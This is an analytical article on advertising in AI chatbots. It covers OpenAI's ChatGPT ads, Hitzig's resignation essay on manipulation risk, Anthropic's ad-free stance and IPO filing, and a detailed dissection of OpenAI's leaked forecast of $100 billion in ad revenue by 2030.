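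Hitzig does not think advertising is wrong in itself, and accepts that models are expensive to run and that ads can help pay for them. Hitzig objects that ChatGPT's ads could draw on what users have told it about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, an "archive of human candor" in Hitzig's words. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* summarises the essay as saying that using this archive to sell things carries a serious risk of manipulation. Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its published principles but feared that later ones would not, because a growing ad business gives a company strong reasons to override its own rules.

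This is close to Anthropic's historical argument, and it challenges OpenAI more directly than the commercials did because it applies even if every promise in the January announcement was sincere. It is also a prediction, so OpenAI's good behaviour in the first months of the test could not refute it. The main counterargument is that users can leave. If ChatGPT began to slip paid recommendations into its answers, a rival without ads would benefit, and Anthropic had just spent millions of dollars telling people that such a rival existed. That should restrain OpenAI as long as users can detect the change, which is difficult when the only sign is a slightly different recommendation.

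Hitzig rejected the choice between ads and a service that only the well-off can use. She asked whether companies can avoid both excluding people and "potentially manipulating them as consumers", a line quoted in Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. The essay proposed three alternatives. Businesses that get a lot of value from AI could pay extra to subsidise everyone else. A company could carry ads but give an independent body binding power over how it uses personal data to target them. Or users' data could pass to a trust or cooperative with a duty to act in their interests.

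The subsidy comes closest to what Anthropic already does, since business customers provide most of the money that supports its free plan. A formal surcharge would be harder to sustain, because business customers could move to a supplier that did not charge one. The two proposals for independent control would add the outside check that OpenAI's principles lack, but either would require OpenAI to give up some control over what could become one of its largest sources of revenue. OpenAI seems unlikely to do that unless a regulator requires it.

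### What each promise costs

Anthropic gives up little by refusing ads. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000. These companies are buying software for work. An ad business would add nothing to what they get and might make them wonder what happens to their data.

Altman's comparison with Texas allows a rough estimate of the income Anthropic gave up. Texas has about 31 million people, so if he was right, Claude had fewer than 31 million users in the United States in February. If ads could have earned Anthropic $20 a year from each user, the total would have been at most $620 million. That is less than 2% of the $33.3 billion in revenue Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026. Claude's audience has probably grown since February, but it would have to grow a great deal before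 ads could compete with business sales.

OpenAI, by contrast, depends mainly on consumers, most of whom pay nothing, and it expects ads to become a large part of its revenue by 2030. A promise like Anthropic's would have required it to give up that income or find it elsewhere. Ads make it easier for OpenAI to afford the free access Altman has committed to, and revenue from corporate customers makes it easier for Anthropic to keep its chatbot free of ads. Neither company has yet had to choose between its principles and its revenue.

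Anthropic also has indirect financial ties to advertising. Google and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest ad businesses, are its two biggest suppliers of computing and own stakes in it. Ad revenue has helped both companies afford such investments.

### The promise and the stock market

Anthropic applied on 26 October 2026 to list on Nasdaq. Rijo found no ad-supported plan or sponsored answers in the filing, and no sign that the company intended to sell ads. In late November, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that Anthropic still ruled out ads in Claude, but that the listing and the company's heavy financial commitments could test that position. It added that advertisers were increasingly interested in Claude's audience.

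Anthropic's amended filing shows $895.4 billion in computing commitments. If business sales slowed while those bills still had to be paid, Claude's free users, who bring in no revenue, would be an obvious place to look for money.

Outside shareholders would struggle to force Anthropic to run ads. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a structure in which the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated purpose and the people it affects against shareholders' financial interests. None of this prohibits ads, and the structure leaves the founders as free to drop the promise as to keep it. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for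 humanity's long-term benefit, and a future management could argue, as OpenAI has, that ads serve such a purpose by paying for wider access.

### Other chatbot makers

The head of Criteo, an online advertising company, told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that many AI platforms would eventually adopt ads, according to Digital Journal's *Many AI companies will adopt advertising says ad chief* (2026). Criteo stands to gain if that happens. Other large chatbot makers' positions on ads vary, and most of those described below date from early 2026 or before, so they may have changed.

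Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* points out that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot carried ads well before ChatGPT did. The commercials' claim that ads "are coming to AI" was therefore already out of date.

Google said in January 2026, two days before OpenAI's announcement, that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, Goldman reported. That is a weaker commitment than Anthropic's, since Google could add ads later without breaking it. Google can afford to wait because it already sells ads beside the AI summaries in its search results, and its wider advertising business can pay for a free chatbot.

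Meta has found a way to earn advertising money from a chatbot without placing ads in it. In October 2025, it announced that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from the company's chatbot, Grok. Of all these plans, this one is closest to what Anthropic's commercials depict. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, began testing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024, but by February 2026 it was phasing out ads because its executives feared the ads would make users doubt its answers.

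## The forecast shown to investors, April 2026

On 9 April 2026, two months after the first ads appeared in ChatGPT, Axios and The Information separately reported how much OpenAI expected to earn from them. OpenAI did not publish the figures itself, and Reuters reported that the company did not immediately respond when asked about the Axios report.

### Two leaks of one forecast

Axios, relying on a single source, reported that OpenAI forecast advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. The Information, drawing on documents, reported a forecast of about $2.4 billion in 2026, nearly $11 billion in 2027 and about $102 billion in 2030, when ads would bring in 36% of OpenAI's total revenue, according to a summary of its article in Ben's Bites, *OpenAI expects ads to generate ~$2.4B in 2026 revenue*.

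The two sets of figures differ by 4% at most, most likely because someone rounded the detailed numbers for a slide. The Information first called its figures "internal projections", and a week later wrote that OpenAI was telling investors to expect the same amounts for 2026 and 2027. The forecast is very likely genuine, because figures from one outlet's source match those in another's documents. The match is not evidence that the forecast is accurate, since both leaks probably come from the same spreadsheet.

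OpenAI expected its ad revenue to grow 40-fold between 2026 and 2030. The growth rate falls each year, but the dollar increases get larger: $8.5 billion in 2027, $14 billion in 2028, $28 billion in 2029 and $47 billion in 2030. Nearly half of the $100 billion comes from growth in the final year, which is the hardest to predict. For comparison, Google earned $294.69 billion from ads in 2025 and Meta earned $196.18 billion, as Sophia noted. PPC Land (2026) argues that Google's search ads, which earned roughly $224 billion that year, are a better comparison than its whole ad business, because OpenAI has no equivalent of YouTube or of Google's network for selling ads on other companies' websites.

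### Advertising within the total forecast

The ad figures are part of a larger forecast that was already circulating in February. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported the total on 20 February, and The Information later gave it as $284 billion, compared with $13 billion in 2025. Ad revenue of $102 billion is 36% of $284 billion, the same share as in the leaked documents. OpenAI had also just raised its revenue outlook for the next five years by about 27%, and The Information listed advertising and hardware among the newer businesses in the revised figures. OpenAI had therefore probably settled on a figure close to $100 billion by the time the first ads ran, or within a few days afterward. If so, it did not extrapolate the figure from the pilot's early sales, which it announced only in late March.

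Ads account for 8% of forecast revenue in 2026, which implies a total of about $30 billion. OpenAI expected ad revenue to grow more than 40-fold between 2026 and 2030, while its other revenue grew 6.6-fold, from about $28 billion to $182 billion. Ads would supply about two-fifths of all the growth. Even without ads, the revenue forecast for 2030 was 14 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

Forecasts this distant are useful to a company raising money because they make its price look more reasonable. Ghaffary reported that the funding round then under way could value OpenAI at more than $850 billion. That is 65 times its 2025 revenue but only three times its forecast 2030 revenue, or 4.7 times if the forecast excludes ads. OpenAI also told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, so it needed to show them where the money might come from.

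The funding round closed nine days before the leaks, and the next large share sale was likely to be a stock market listing. EMARKETER expected the listing as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, in *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year*. In May, Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* mentioned reports of a listing as early as September, valuing the company at around $1 trillion. By October, OpenAI was considering a delay until early 2027, according to Begeek's *OpenAI face à la réalité de ses revenus et de ses dépenses* (2026). Public investors will want the same evidence of future revenue that private investors did, and by then they will have at least a year of ad sales to compare with the forecast.

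OpenAI's later dealings with investors give some idea of how reliable its numbers are. In October 2026 it told them that its annualized revenue was $20 billion below the $70 billion it had earlier indicated for September, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). In December the figure was still about $50 billion, almost a fifth below its own fourth-quarter forecast, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised* (2026), which cited the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal.

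OpenAI's revenue for 2026 will almost certainly exceed the $30 billion implied by the forecast it was showing investors in the spring. Its annualized revenue rose from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion by September. These shortfalls seem to be against higher targets that it set later. The October correction is more worrying. If OpenAI could be $20 billion out on the revenue of a month that had only just ended, its forecast for 2030 needs very wide margins of error.

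### Users and revenue per user

The forecast for 2026 works out to 0.7 billion advertisable users at $3.50 each, or about $2.4 billion. For 2030, it is 1.7 billion users at $60 each, or $102 billion.

The most detailed version of these figures comes from a research note that the British bank Barclays published on 14 April, five days after the leaks. In the table below, the revenue figures come from Axios and the others from PPC Land's description of the Barclays note. The user numbers and comparisons with Google for 2027 to 2029 are calculated from the other figures.

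| Year | Ad revenue | Growth on year before | Advertisable users | Revenue per user | Growth on year before | Revenue per query | Share of Google's 2025 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | – | 0.7 billion | $3.50 | – | $0.002 | 6% |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4× | 0.9 billion | $12 | 3.4× | $0.008 | 19% |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3× | 1.2 billion | $20 | 1.7× | $0.014 | 32% |
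| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1× | 1.5 billion | $35 | 1.8× | $0.024 | 56% |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9× | 1.7 billion | $60 | 1.7× | $0.041 | 96% |
| 2030 as a multiple of 2026 | 40× | – | 2.4× | 17× | – | 17× | 17× |

Most of the growth has to come from revenue per user. If OpenAI reached 1.7 billion advertisable users but still earned $3.50 from each, it would make about $6 billion in 2030. If it earned $60 from each user but the number of users stayed at its 2026 level, it would make about $42 billion. *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?*, an analysis by the digital advertising trade newsletter Mobile Dev Memo, also concludes that revenue per user matters most. It gives the required growth in revenue per user as 151% a year, but that is the rate for total ad revenue. Revenue per user has to grow by about 103% a year, roughly doubling every year for four years.

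The $60 must be an average over the 1.7 billion people who can see ads. Axios reported that OpenAI expected 2.75 billion weekly users in 2030, an assumption itself open to doubt, and $60 from each of them would come to $165 billion. Spread over all weekly users, $100 billion is about $36 each. Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030*, observes that $60 matches what Meta already earns per user, and Mobile Dev Memo gives Meta's 2025 figure as $57.03. But Meta's figure is an average over everyone who uses its apps, and on the nearest equivalent basis OpenAI was aiming for a little under two-thirds of Meta's level. That makes the target look less extreme, though still high for a text chatbot compared with Facebook and Instagram.

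The $3.50 for 2026 is misleading in the other direction. When Barclays published its note, OpenAI was showing ads only in the United States. Mobile Dev Memo estimates that about 15% of ChatGPT's 920 million weekly users were American and that about 85% of the Americans on the Free and Go plans could see ads, which makes fewer than 120 million people. A count of 0.7 billion users must therefore include many in countries where OpenAI had not yet sold ads, and this lowers the average. OpenAI could achieve some of the 17-fold increase just by launching ads in more countries and running them for a full year. The fivefold increase from $12 in 2027 to $60 in 2030 is a better guide to how much more the ads themselves would have to earn.

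However, launching in more countries would not bring in much revenue without better ads. Shortly before the leaks, Mobile Dev Memo roughly estimated that OpenAI would earn just over $1 billion a year if it showed the ads it then had to every free user in the world. That is less than half the forecast for 2026 and about $1.50 for each of the 700 million users.

Where users live also affects the average. Advertisers pay far more to reach Americans than people in most other countries, and ChatGPT's new users will mostly live outside the United States. Mobile Dev Memo's calculation, which works backwards from $100 billion, assumes that only 10% of weekly users in 2030 will be in the United States and Canada, with 20% in Europe, 42% in the Asia-Pacific region and 28% in the rest of the world. If advertisable users divide in the same way, and each one in the United States and Canada brings in five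 times as much as each one elsewhere, an average of $60 requires about $214 from each user in those two countries and about $43 from each user elsewhere.

### Revenue per query

Barclays also expressed the forecast as revenue per query. It assumed that each advertisable user would enter four queries a day throughout the period, so total queries would rise from about 1 trillion in 2026 to about 2.5 trillion in 2030. Revenue per query would rise from about a quarter of a cent to 4.1 cents. For comparison, Barclays calculated that Google's search revenue in 2025 was about 4.3 cents per search, based on 5.25 trillion searches. ChatGPT's revenue per query would rise from 6% of Google's 2025 figure to 96%.

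The constant figure of four queries a day could prove too low or too high. If people asked eight questions a day, OpenAI would need only about two cents from each to earn the same amount, although it would also have to compute twice as many answers. If they asked fewer than four, it would need more from each. Early evidence pointed toward fewer questions. Digiday reported data from the research firm Apptopia showing that the average daily user's time in ChatGPT fell from 25.2 minutes on 2 March to 20.6 minutes on 11 May. However, time spent doesn't directly measure the number of queries, and Digiday found no direct link between the decline and the ads.

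### Barclays restated OpenAI's numbers

The table that PPC Land presents as a Barclays projection almost certainly draws on OpenAI's own forecasts rather than an independent estimate by the bank. On 10 April, four days before the note, Drecksler attributed the same figures to OpenAI's internal forecasts: revenue per user of $3.50 in 2026, $12 in 2027 and nearly $60 in 2030, with ads making up 36% of total revenue that year. Mobile Dev Memo also treats $3.50 and $60 as OpenAI's projections. Barclays' totals of $2.4 billion for 2026 and $102 billion for 2030 match those in The Information's documents.

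Barclays' figures for revenue per query are OpenAI's revenue per user divided by an assumed number of queries, so they contain no separate forecast of how well the ads will sell. At four queries a day, or 1,460 a year, OpenAI's $60 per user comes to 4.1 cents a query, and the same division reproduces Barclays' figures for all the other years. The number of advertisable users could also come from the leak, since $2.4 billion divided by $3.50 is 0.69 billion and $102 billion divided by $60 is 1.7 billion. Barclays seems to have added the assumption about daily queries and the comparison with Google. It may also have worked out some of the figures for 2028 and 2029 itself, but they fit the revenue that Axios had already reported.

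Other firms' names then became attached to the figures. Emarketer published a table of the Barclays figures. In May, Digiday credited the path from $25 billion to $53 billion to $102 billion to Enders Analysis, another research firm, and the figures per user and per query to Emarketer. Yet on 1 May, Emarketer's analyst Nate Elliott had called OpenAI's target "wildly unrealistic" in the firm's podcast episode *AI Assistants That Sell You Things On The Side*, and said that its own forthcoming estimates would not support the target. The figures credited to Barclays, Enders and Emarketer probably all come from OpenAI rather than from independent forecasts.

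### More ads, higher prices and more clicks

At 4.1 cents a query, OpenAI would earn $41 per thousand queries, up from about $2.40 in the 2026 forecast. That amount depends on how many ads it shows and how much each ad earns.

Showing more ads is the simplest change. OpenAI charged $60 for a thousand showings when the test began, but by mid-April the price had fallen as low as $25. At $25, OpenAI would need to show about 1,640 ads per thousand queries to earn $41, or more than one and a half ads per answer on average. At $60, it would need about 680, or roughly two ads for every three answers. Many queries have nothing to do with buying, and OpenAI had excluded sensitive subjects from its test. Elliott thought that anyone trying to reach $100 billion would soon be "putting ads in every turn of conversation".

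If OpenAI showed an ad with only one query in four, it would have to earn $164 per thousand showings. It would earn that if, for example, 5% of showings led to a click and advertisers paid $3.28 per click. With a lower click rate, OpenAI would need a higher price per click, but advertisers will pay a high price only if the people who click go on to buy something.

In late 2026, shops earned $0.89 from each visit through a ChatGPT ad, compared with $2.45 from each visit through a Google search ad, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. Rijo calculates that a shop would have to pay only about $0.26 for a ChatGPT click to match its return from Google. One advertiser's account showed a price of $1.72. A single account is little evidence of the average price, but a shop that pays $1.72 for a visit and earns $0.89 from it will not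 keep buying for long. Criteo had reported a more encouraging result early in the pilot, when it found that people who arrived at shops from AI chatbots were 1.5 times as likely to buy as those from other referral sources. That was one company's figure from a small test, and PPC Land treats it with caution.

OpenAI could make each ad impression more valuable by targeting ads better. Mobile Dev Memo argues that this is how Meta and Google earn so much per user, and that OpenAI will never reach its target by charging for impressions alone. Advertisers report their sales to the platform, whose software uses this data to identify which people tend to buy and shows the ad mainly to people like them. Suppose a shop makes $30 on each sale before advertising costs. If a thousand impressions lead to one sale, the shop can pay up to $30 for them. If better targeting raises that to five sales, it can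 pay up to $150, without users seeing more ads. ChatGPT's ads were still primitive in April, which Mobile Dev Memo considers encouraging because they have so much room to improve.

Showing more ads could also drive users away, as Mobile Dev Memo notes, and OpenAI's forecast leaves little room for error on the number of either. Elliott listed several other things that would have to go right at once. More people would have to use chatbots, and they would have to keep choosing ChatGPT over its competitors and have longer conversations with it. Enough of them would have to stay on the plans that carry ads and talk about things that advertisers care about. OpenAI would also have to build an advertising system it did not have and launch it in about 200 countries. Because these factors multiply, OpenAI would earn only about half of its target if it fell a fifth short on users, on ads per query and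 on the price of each ad.

### Google's revenue per query could change

The 96% figure compares ChatGPT's revenue per query in 2030 with Google's in 2025. PPC Land quotes the marketer Steven Plimmer, who objected that the figure makes sense only "if Google does nothing to increase its own RPQ" (revenue per query). Google's search revenue grew 17% year over year in the fourth quarter of 2025, though some of that growth came from more searches. If Google's revenue per query rose by 5% a year until 2030, it would reach about 5.5 cents, and ChatGPT's 4.1 cents would be 75% of that.

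That would change the comparison, but OpenAI would still need to earn 4.1 cents a query. A higher figure at Google might even help OpenAI if it came from advertisers learning to value ads beside AI answers, but it would be bad news if Google's ads had become so effective that advertisers saw no reason to spend elsewhere.

Google's revenue per query could also fall. In May 2026 or soon after, Google built AI Mode, its own chatbot, into its main search service. *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* (Battelle, 2026) reports that by September more than a billion people were using AI Mode and its queries were doubling every quarter. AI Mode users type longer questions and ask more follow-ups. If Google can show fewer ads with those, it will earn less per query even if its total revenue keeps growing. At the end of October, Google's shares fell more than 12% in a day, which Battelle interpreted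 as a sign that its core business was vulnerable in the move from traditional search to AI answers.

A decline of this kind would bring ChatGPT closer to Google's level without increasing OpenAI's revenue. It would also suggest that conversations are worth less to advertisers than searches, even at Google, which has the most advertisers and 25 years of practice. Google's results from AI Mode are therefore more relevant to OpenAI's forecast than its 2025 average, which mostly reflects ordinary searches.

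### Forecasts and guesses

On the day of the leaks, Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, advised OpenAI to stop giving investors long-range revenue forecasts. He doubted that anyone could take a revenue figure for 2030 seriously, and noted that Jim Chanos, an analyst known for his scepticism, had suggested in February that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses". Peers thought $2.4 billion was ambitious for a two-month-old product, and the later figures even more so. In January he had warned in The Information that ad businesses usually take a long time to build. Netflix introduced ads in late 2022, and Emarketer expected them to earn only $3.26 billion in the United States in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because Netflix shows ads on only one of its paid plans, while most ChatGPT users are on a plan with ads.

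It seems fair to call the 2030 figure a guess. In early April OpenAI had two months of sales from one country, at prices that were already falling, and nobody could work out from them what a user in Indonesia or Brazil would be worth four years later. The figures for revenue per user look as if they were chosen to reach a target. They rise through $12, $20 and $35 to about $60, which is close to what Meta earned per user in 2025. OpenAI may have taken what a mature advertising company earns per user and assumed that it would earn the same by the end of the decade. The round numbers are only weak evidence of this, because reporters or Barclays may have rounded them.

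Still, OpenAI needed an estimate of its future revenue to decide how much to commit to spending. It was planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, much of it on data centres that take years to build, and the investors paying for them could reasonably ask to see the estimate. Stating the assumptions behind the forecast also lets investors calculate how the result would change if they disagreed with one of them. For example, an investor who accepts the figure of 1.7 billion advertisable users but thinks $20 each is more realistic would expect $34 billion in ad revenue.

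Some informed outsiders also took the target seriously. After working through the numbers, Mobile Dev Memo called it a formidable but surmountable challenge, partly because OpenAI had hired so many people from Meta. It said it would become sceptical if OpenAI did not have much better targeting and measurement within six to twelve months. In July the securities firm New Street Research published its own projection of more than $100 billion, according to MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026).

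The forecast's early figures are more useful to a sceptical investor than the one for 2030, because OpenAI has to account for them soon and the later figures build on them. If ads earned $5.5 billion in 2027 instead of the forecast $11 billion, and then grew as fast as OpenAI expected, they would bring in $50 billion in 2030 rather than $100 billion.

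## The assumption of 2.75 billion weekly users

ChatGPT had about 920 million weekly users when Axios reported the forecast in April 2026, and OpenAI assumed that its audience would roughly triple by 2030. The 2.75 billion figure covers all of "OpenAI's products", while most of the user figures OpenAI has announced cover only ChatGPT.

### From 100 million to 1.2 billion

At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, Altman said that ChatGPT had grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). Much of that growth came in 2025. *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* (Digital Watch) gives figures of 500 million at the end of March and 700 million in August.

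On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models reached "more than one billion active users", but did not say whether these were weekly users. CTV News reported that the figure covered all OpenAI's products, including the programming tool Codex and ChatGPT Work, which connects the chatbot to other applications. ChatGPT alone passed a billion weekly users in August, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

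In late September OpenAI cited "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could mean ChatGPT's users alone or include those of its other products. Sources since then have mostly taken it as ChatGPT's own figure. According to Sacra's *OpenAI*, Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, said on 2 November that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion. The distinction makes little difference for now, because ChatGPT Work and Codex together had just over 35 million weekly users in September, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Even if none of those people used ordinary ChatGPT, they would add only 3% to the total.

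| Date | Weekly users | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | ChatGPT |
| February 2025 | 400 million | ChatGPT |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | 700 million | ChatGPT |
| October 2025 | More than 800 million | ChatGPT |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million | ChatGPT |
| 31 July 2026 | More than 1 billion "active users" | All OpenAI products |
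| August 2026 | 1 billion | ChatGPT |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Unclear at first, later given as ChatGPT |
| Early December 2026 | More than 1.2 billion | ChatGPT |

One person can count as several users in these figures. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in a September 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities. OpenAI counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so someone with work and personal accounts counted twice, as did someone who used ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the duplication. In late 2022, Meta estimated in its *Form 10-Q* that duplicates made up about 11% of Facebook's monthly accounts. If the same share applied to ChatGPT, its 1.2 billion users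 would be about 1.07 billion people. Advertisers gain little from reaching one person through two accounts, so OpenAI would have to earn correspondingly more from each person.

### The growth still needed

To get from 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 to 2.75 billion at the end of 2030, OpenAI needs growth of about 21.5% a year. If it needs to average 2.75 billion over 2030, since ad revenue depends on how many people use its products throughout the year, the required growth is about 25% a year. ChatGPT grew about 50% in the year to September 2026.

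OpenAI has to add 1.55 billion users in 51 months, or about 30 million a month. ChatGPT added about 30 million a month between late 2023 and October 2025, and about 33 million a month in the year after that. OpenAI could therefore reach its target by continuing to add users about as fast as it has so far. It is also ahead of where steady percentage growth from 920 million in April 2026 to 2.75 billion at the end of 2030 would have put it by September, which is about 1.03 billion users.

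Growth has been very uneven, though. ChatGPT took more than four months to go from 800 million to 900 million weekly users and more than another five to reach a billion, a rate of about 20 million a month. It then added 200 million in about two months. The jump could reflect a real surge or a change in how OpenAI counts users, and OpenAI's published statements don't settle which. In early December the company was still giving the figure as "more than 1.2 billion", according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Because that figure is rounded, the true number could be tens of millions higher, so it is not good evidence that growth stalled. If OpenAI went back to adding 20 million users a month, it would end 2030 with about 2.2 billion.

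OpenAI has already missed one important user target. It wanted ChatGPT to have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but growth slowed late that year, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. ChatGPT did not pass 900 million until February 2026, so OpenAI must have missed the target by more than 10%. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) attributes part of the delay to competition from Google's Gemini and cheaper Chinese models.

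OpenAI called the Journal's story "prime clickbait", according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026). Altman and Friar called it "ridiculous", but then discussed their agreement on buying computing power. In the quoted replies, neither the company nor the two executives disputed the user figures. Still, reaching a billion users seven months late is a much smaller problem than being unable to sell ads, and a similar delay in reaching 2.75 billion would set OpenAI back by only part of a year's growth.

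### More than half of the internet outside China

About 6 billion people use the internet, and roughly 1.1 billion of them are in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. The target of 2.75 billion weekly users is 46% of everyone online, or 56% of the 4.9 billion people online outside China. ChatGPT's current audience is about a quarter of those 4.9 billion. More people will come online by 2030, but even if the number outside China rose to 5.5 billion, OpenAI would need half of them to use ChatGPT every week.

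Meta's experience shows that a company can reach 2.75 billion people a week without China, which blocks Meta's main apps. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp in the third quarter of 2026. Meta's weekly audience must be larger, because it also includes people who don't use the apps every day. But Meta has four apps, two of them built for messaging, and people use those partly because their friends and relatives do. A chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends have never tried it, which makes it easy to start using and easy to leave.

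Facebook on its own is a closer comparison. Meta (2024) reported that Facebook had 2.11 billion daily users and 3.07 billion monthly users at the end of 2023, so its weekly audience was somewhere between the two. OpenAI is therefore aiming for an audience about as large as Facebook's was after nearly twenty years.

Facebook took about eight years to grow from a billion monthly users in 2012 to 2.8 billion at the end of 2020. The 2020 figure comes from a data vendor's copy of Meta's results, Zacks' *Meta Platforms (META)* (2024). OpenAI has given itself a little over four years for almost the same growth. Its target is also stricter because it counts weekly users, and someone who visits once a month is missing from most weekly counts. In OpenAI's favour, ChatGPT reached its first billion users in 44 months, compared with Facebook's 103, and far more people have smartphones now than in 2012.

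Facebook's growth also slowed sharply at about the size OpenAI hopes to reach. Its monthly users increased by 12% in 2020, when much of the world was stuck at home, but by only 4% in 2021 and less than 2% in 2022. If ChatGPT reached a similar limit at a somewhat smaller size, because some people have no regular use for a chatbot, a linear projection of its past growth would badly overstate its audience in 2030.

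Other chatbots are competing for the same people. Google and Meta report monthly users, which makes their figures look larger relative to ChatGPT's weekly ones. By the companies' own counts, Gemini passed a billion monthly users about 41 months after launch, and Meta AI did so in 20 months. Both companies put their chatbots inside products that people already had. The News in Data also gives estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower, which measures every app in the same way. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, about a quarter less than the 900 million Google claimed at the time, while ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion.

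The difference in how much people use them may be larger. OpenAI claimed in March that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. People can use more than one chatbot, so Gemini can gain users without ChatGPT losing them. But many of the people OpenAI still has to win own Android phones, which come with Gemini, and they will need a reason to install ChatGPT.

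### Why only 1.7 billion people would see ads

According to figures that PPC Land attributes to Barclays, OpenAI would have 1.7 billion users it could show ads to in 2030, or 62% of the 2.75 billion weekly users. That would leave more than a billion who see no ads. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of this group, but other figures allow a rough one.

Subscribers explain less of the gap than one might expect. In November 2025 OpenAI expected 8.5% of weekly users to pay for ChatGPT by 2030, as Reuters reported. That share of 2.75 billion is about 234 million people, and any of them on the Go plan would still see ads. (OpenAI is already close to this share. It had more than 100 million paying users in early December 2026, about 8% of the total, though it may be counting Go subscribers and business accounts too.)

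That leaves about 2.5 billion people. Mobile Dev Memo estimated that 85% of Americans on the Free and Go plans could see ads. If the same share applied to the 2.5 billion, about 2.1 billion could see ads.

Other reasons must account for the remaining 400 million or so. OpenAI was selling ads in 89 countries by October 2026, which did not include everywhere that people use ChatGPT. Many countries have younger populations than the United States, so they probably have more users who are too young to see ads. OpenAI limited its original test to logged-in adults, which left out the people it counts only by their cookies. Some people may also use only products that carry no ads.

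Timing may explain part of the gap. If 2.75 billion is the number of weekly users at the end of 2030 and 1.7 billion is an average for the year, the two figures are not strictly comparable. If weekly users grew 21.5% during 2030, they would average about 2.5 billion, and 68% of them would be advertisable.

### Where the next users live and what they are worth

The best public evidence of how much less advertisers pay to reach people outside North America is Meta's revenue per user by region, which it last reported for 2023. Meta then stopped reporting Facebook's user numbers, as MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 4Q'23 Update* noted.

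The table shows those 2023 figures alongside the mix of users Mobile Dev Memo assumed for ChatGPT in 2030. The last column raises each of Meta's regional figures by the same percentage so that they average $60. This assumes that advertisable users are spread across regions in the same way as weekly users.

| Region | Meta's revenue per user, 2023 | Facebook's monthly users, end of 2023 | ChatGPT's assumed weekly users, 2030 | Revenue per user needed for a $60 average |
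|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada | $226.93 | 272 million | 275 million | $269 |
| Europe | $75.57 | 408 million | 550 million | $90 |
| Asia-Pacific | $20.04 | 1,367 million | 1,155 million | $24 |
| Rest of the world | $15.83 | 1,018 million | 770 million | $19 |
| World | $44.60 | 3,065 million | 2,750 million | $60 |

Meta's figures for revenue per user are somewhat inflated because the revenue includes Instagram and virtual reality headsets, while the user numbers cover only Facebook and Messenger. The differences between regions are more useful than the amounts. A user in the United States or Canada brought in three times as much as one in Europe, 11 times as much as one in the Asia-Pacific region and 14 times as much as one in the rest of the world.

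OpenAI has little room left to grow in the United States and Canada, the most valuable region. Mobile Dev Memo estimated that 15% of ChatGPT's users were American when it had 920 million. If that share still holds at 1.2 billion, OpenAI already has about 180 million American users. Reaching 275 million in the two countries would supply only about 6% of the new users it needs, and would mean that seven in ten people there, children included, used its products every week. The assumed European audience also looks generous, since it is a third larger than Facebook's was in 2023. If either number is too high, OpenAI will have to find even more of its users in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

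At Meta's 2023 rates, Mobile Dev Memo's regional mix of users would bring in an average of about $51 each, or $86 billion from 1.7 billion people. Facebook's actual mix would bring in $44.60 each, or $76 billion. To average $60 per user, OpenAI would have to earn 18% more in every region than Meta did in 2023, or 35% more if its users were distributed like Facebook's. Meta earns more per user now than it did in 2023 and will probably earn more again by 2030, so OpenAI might not have to outdo Meta, but it would have to come fairly close with a product that first carried ads in 2026.

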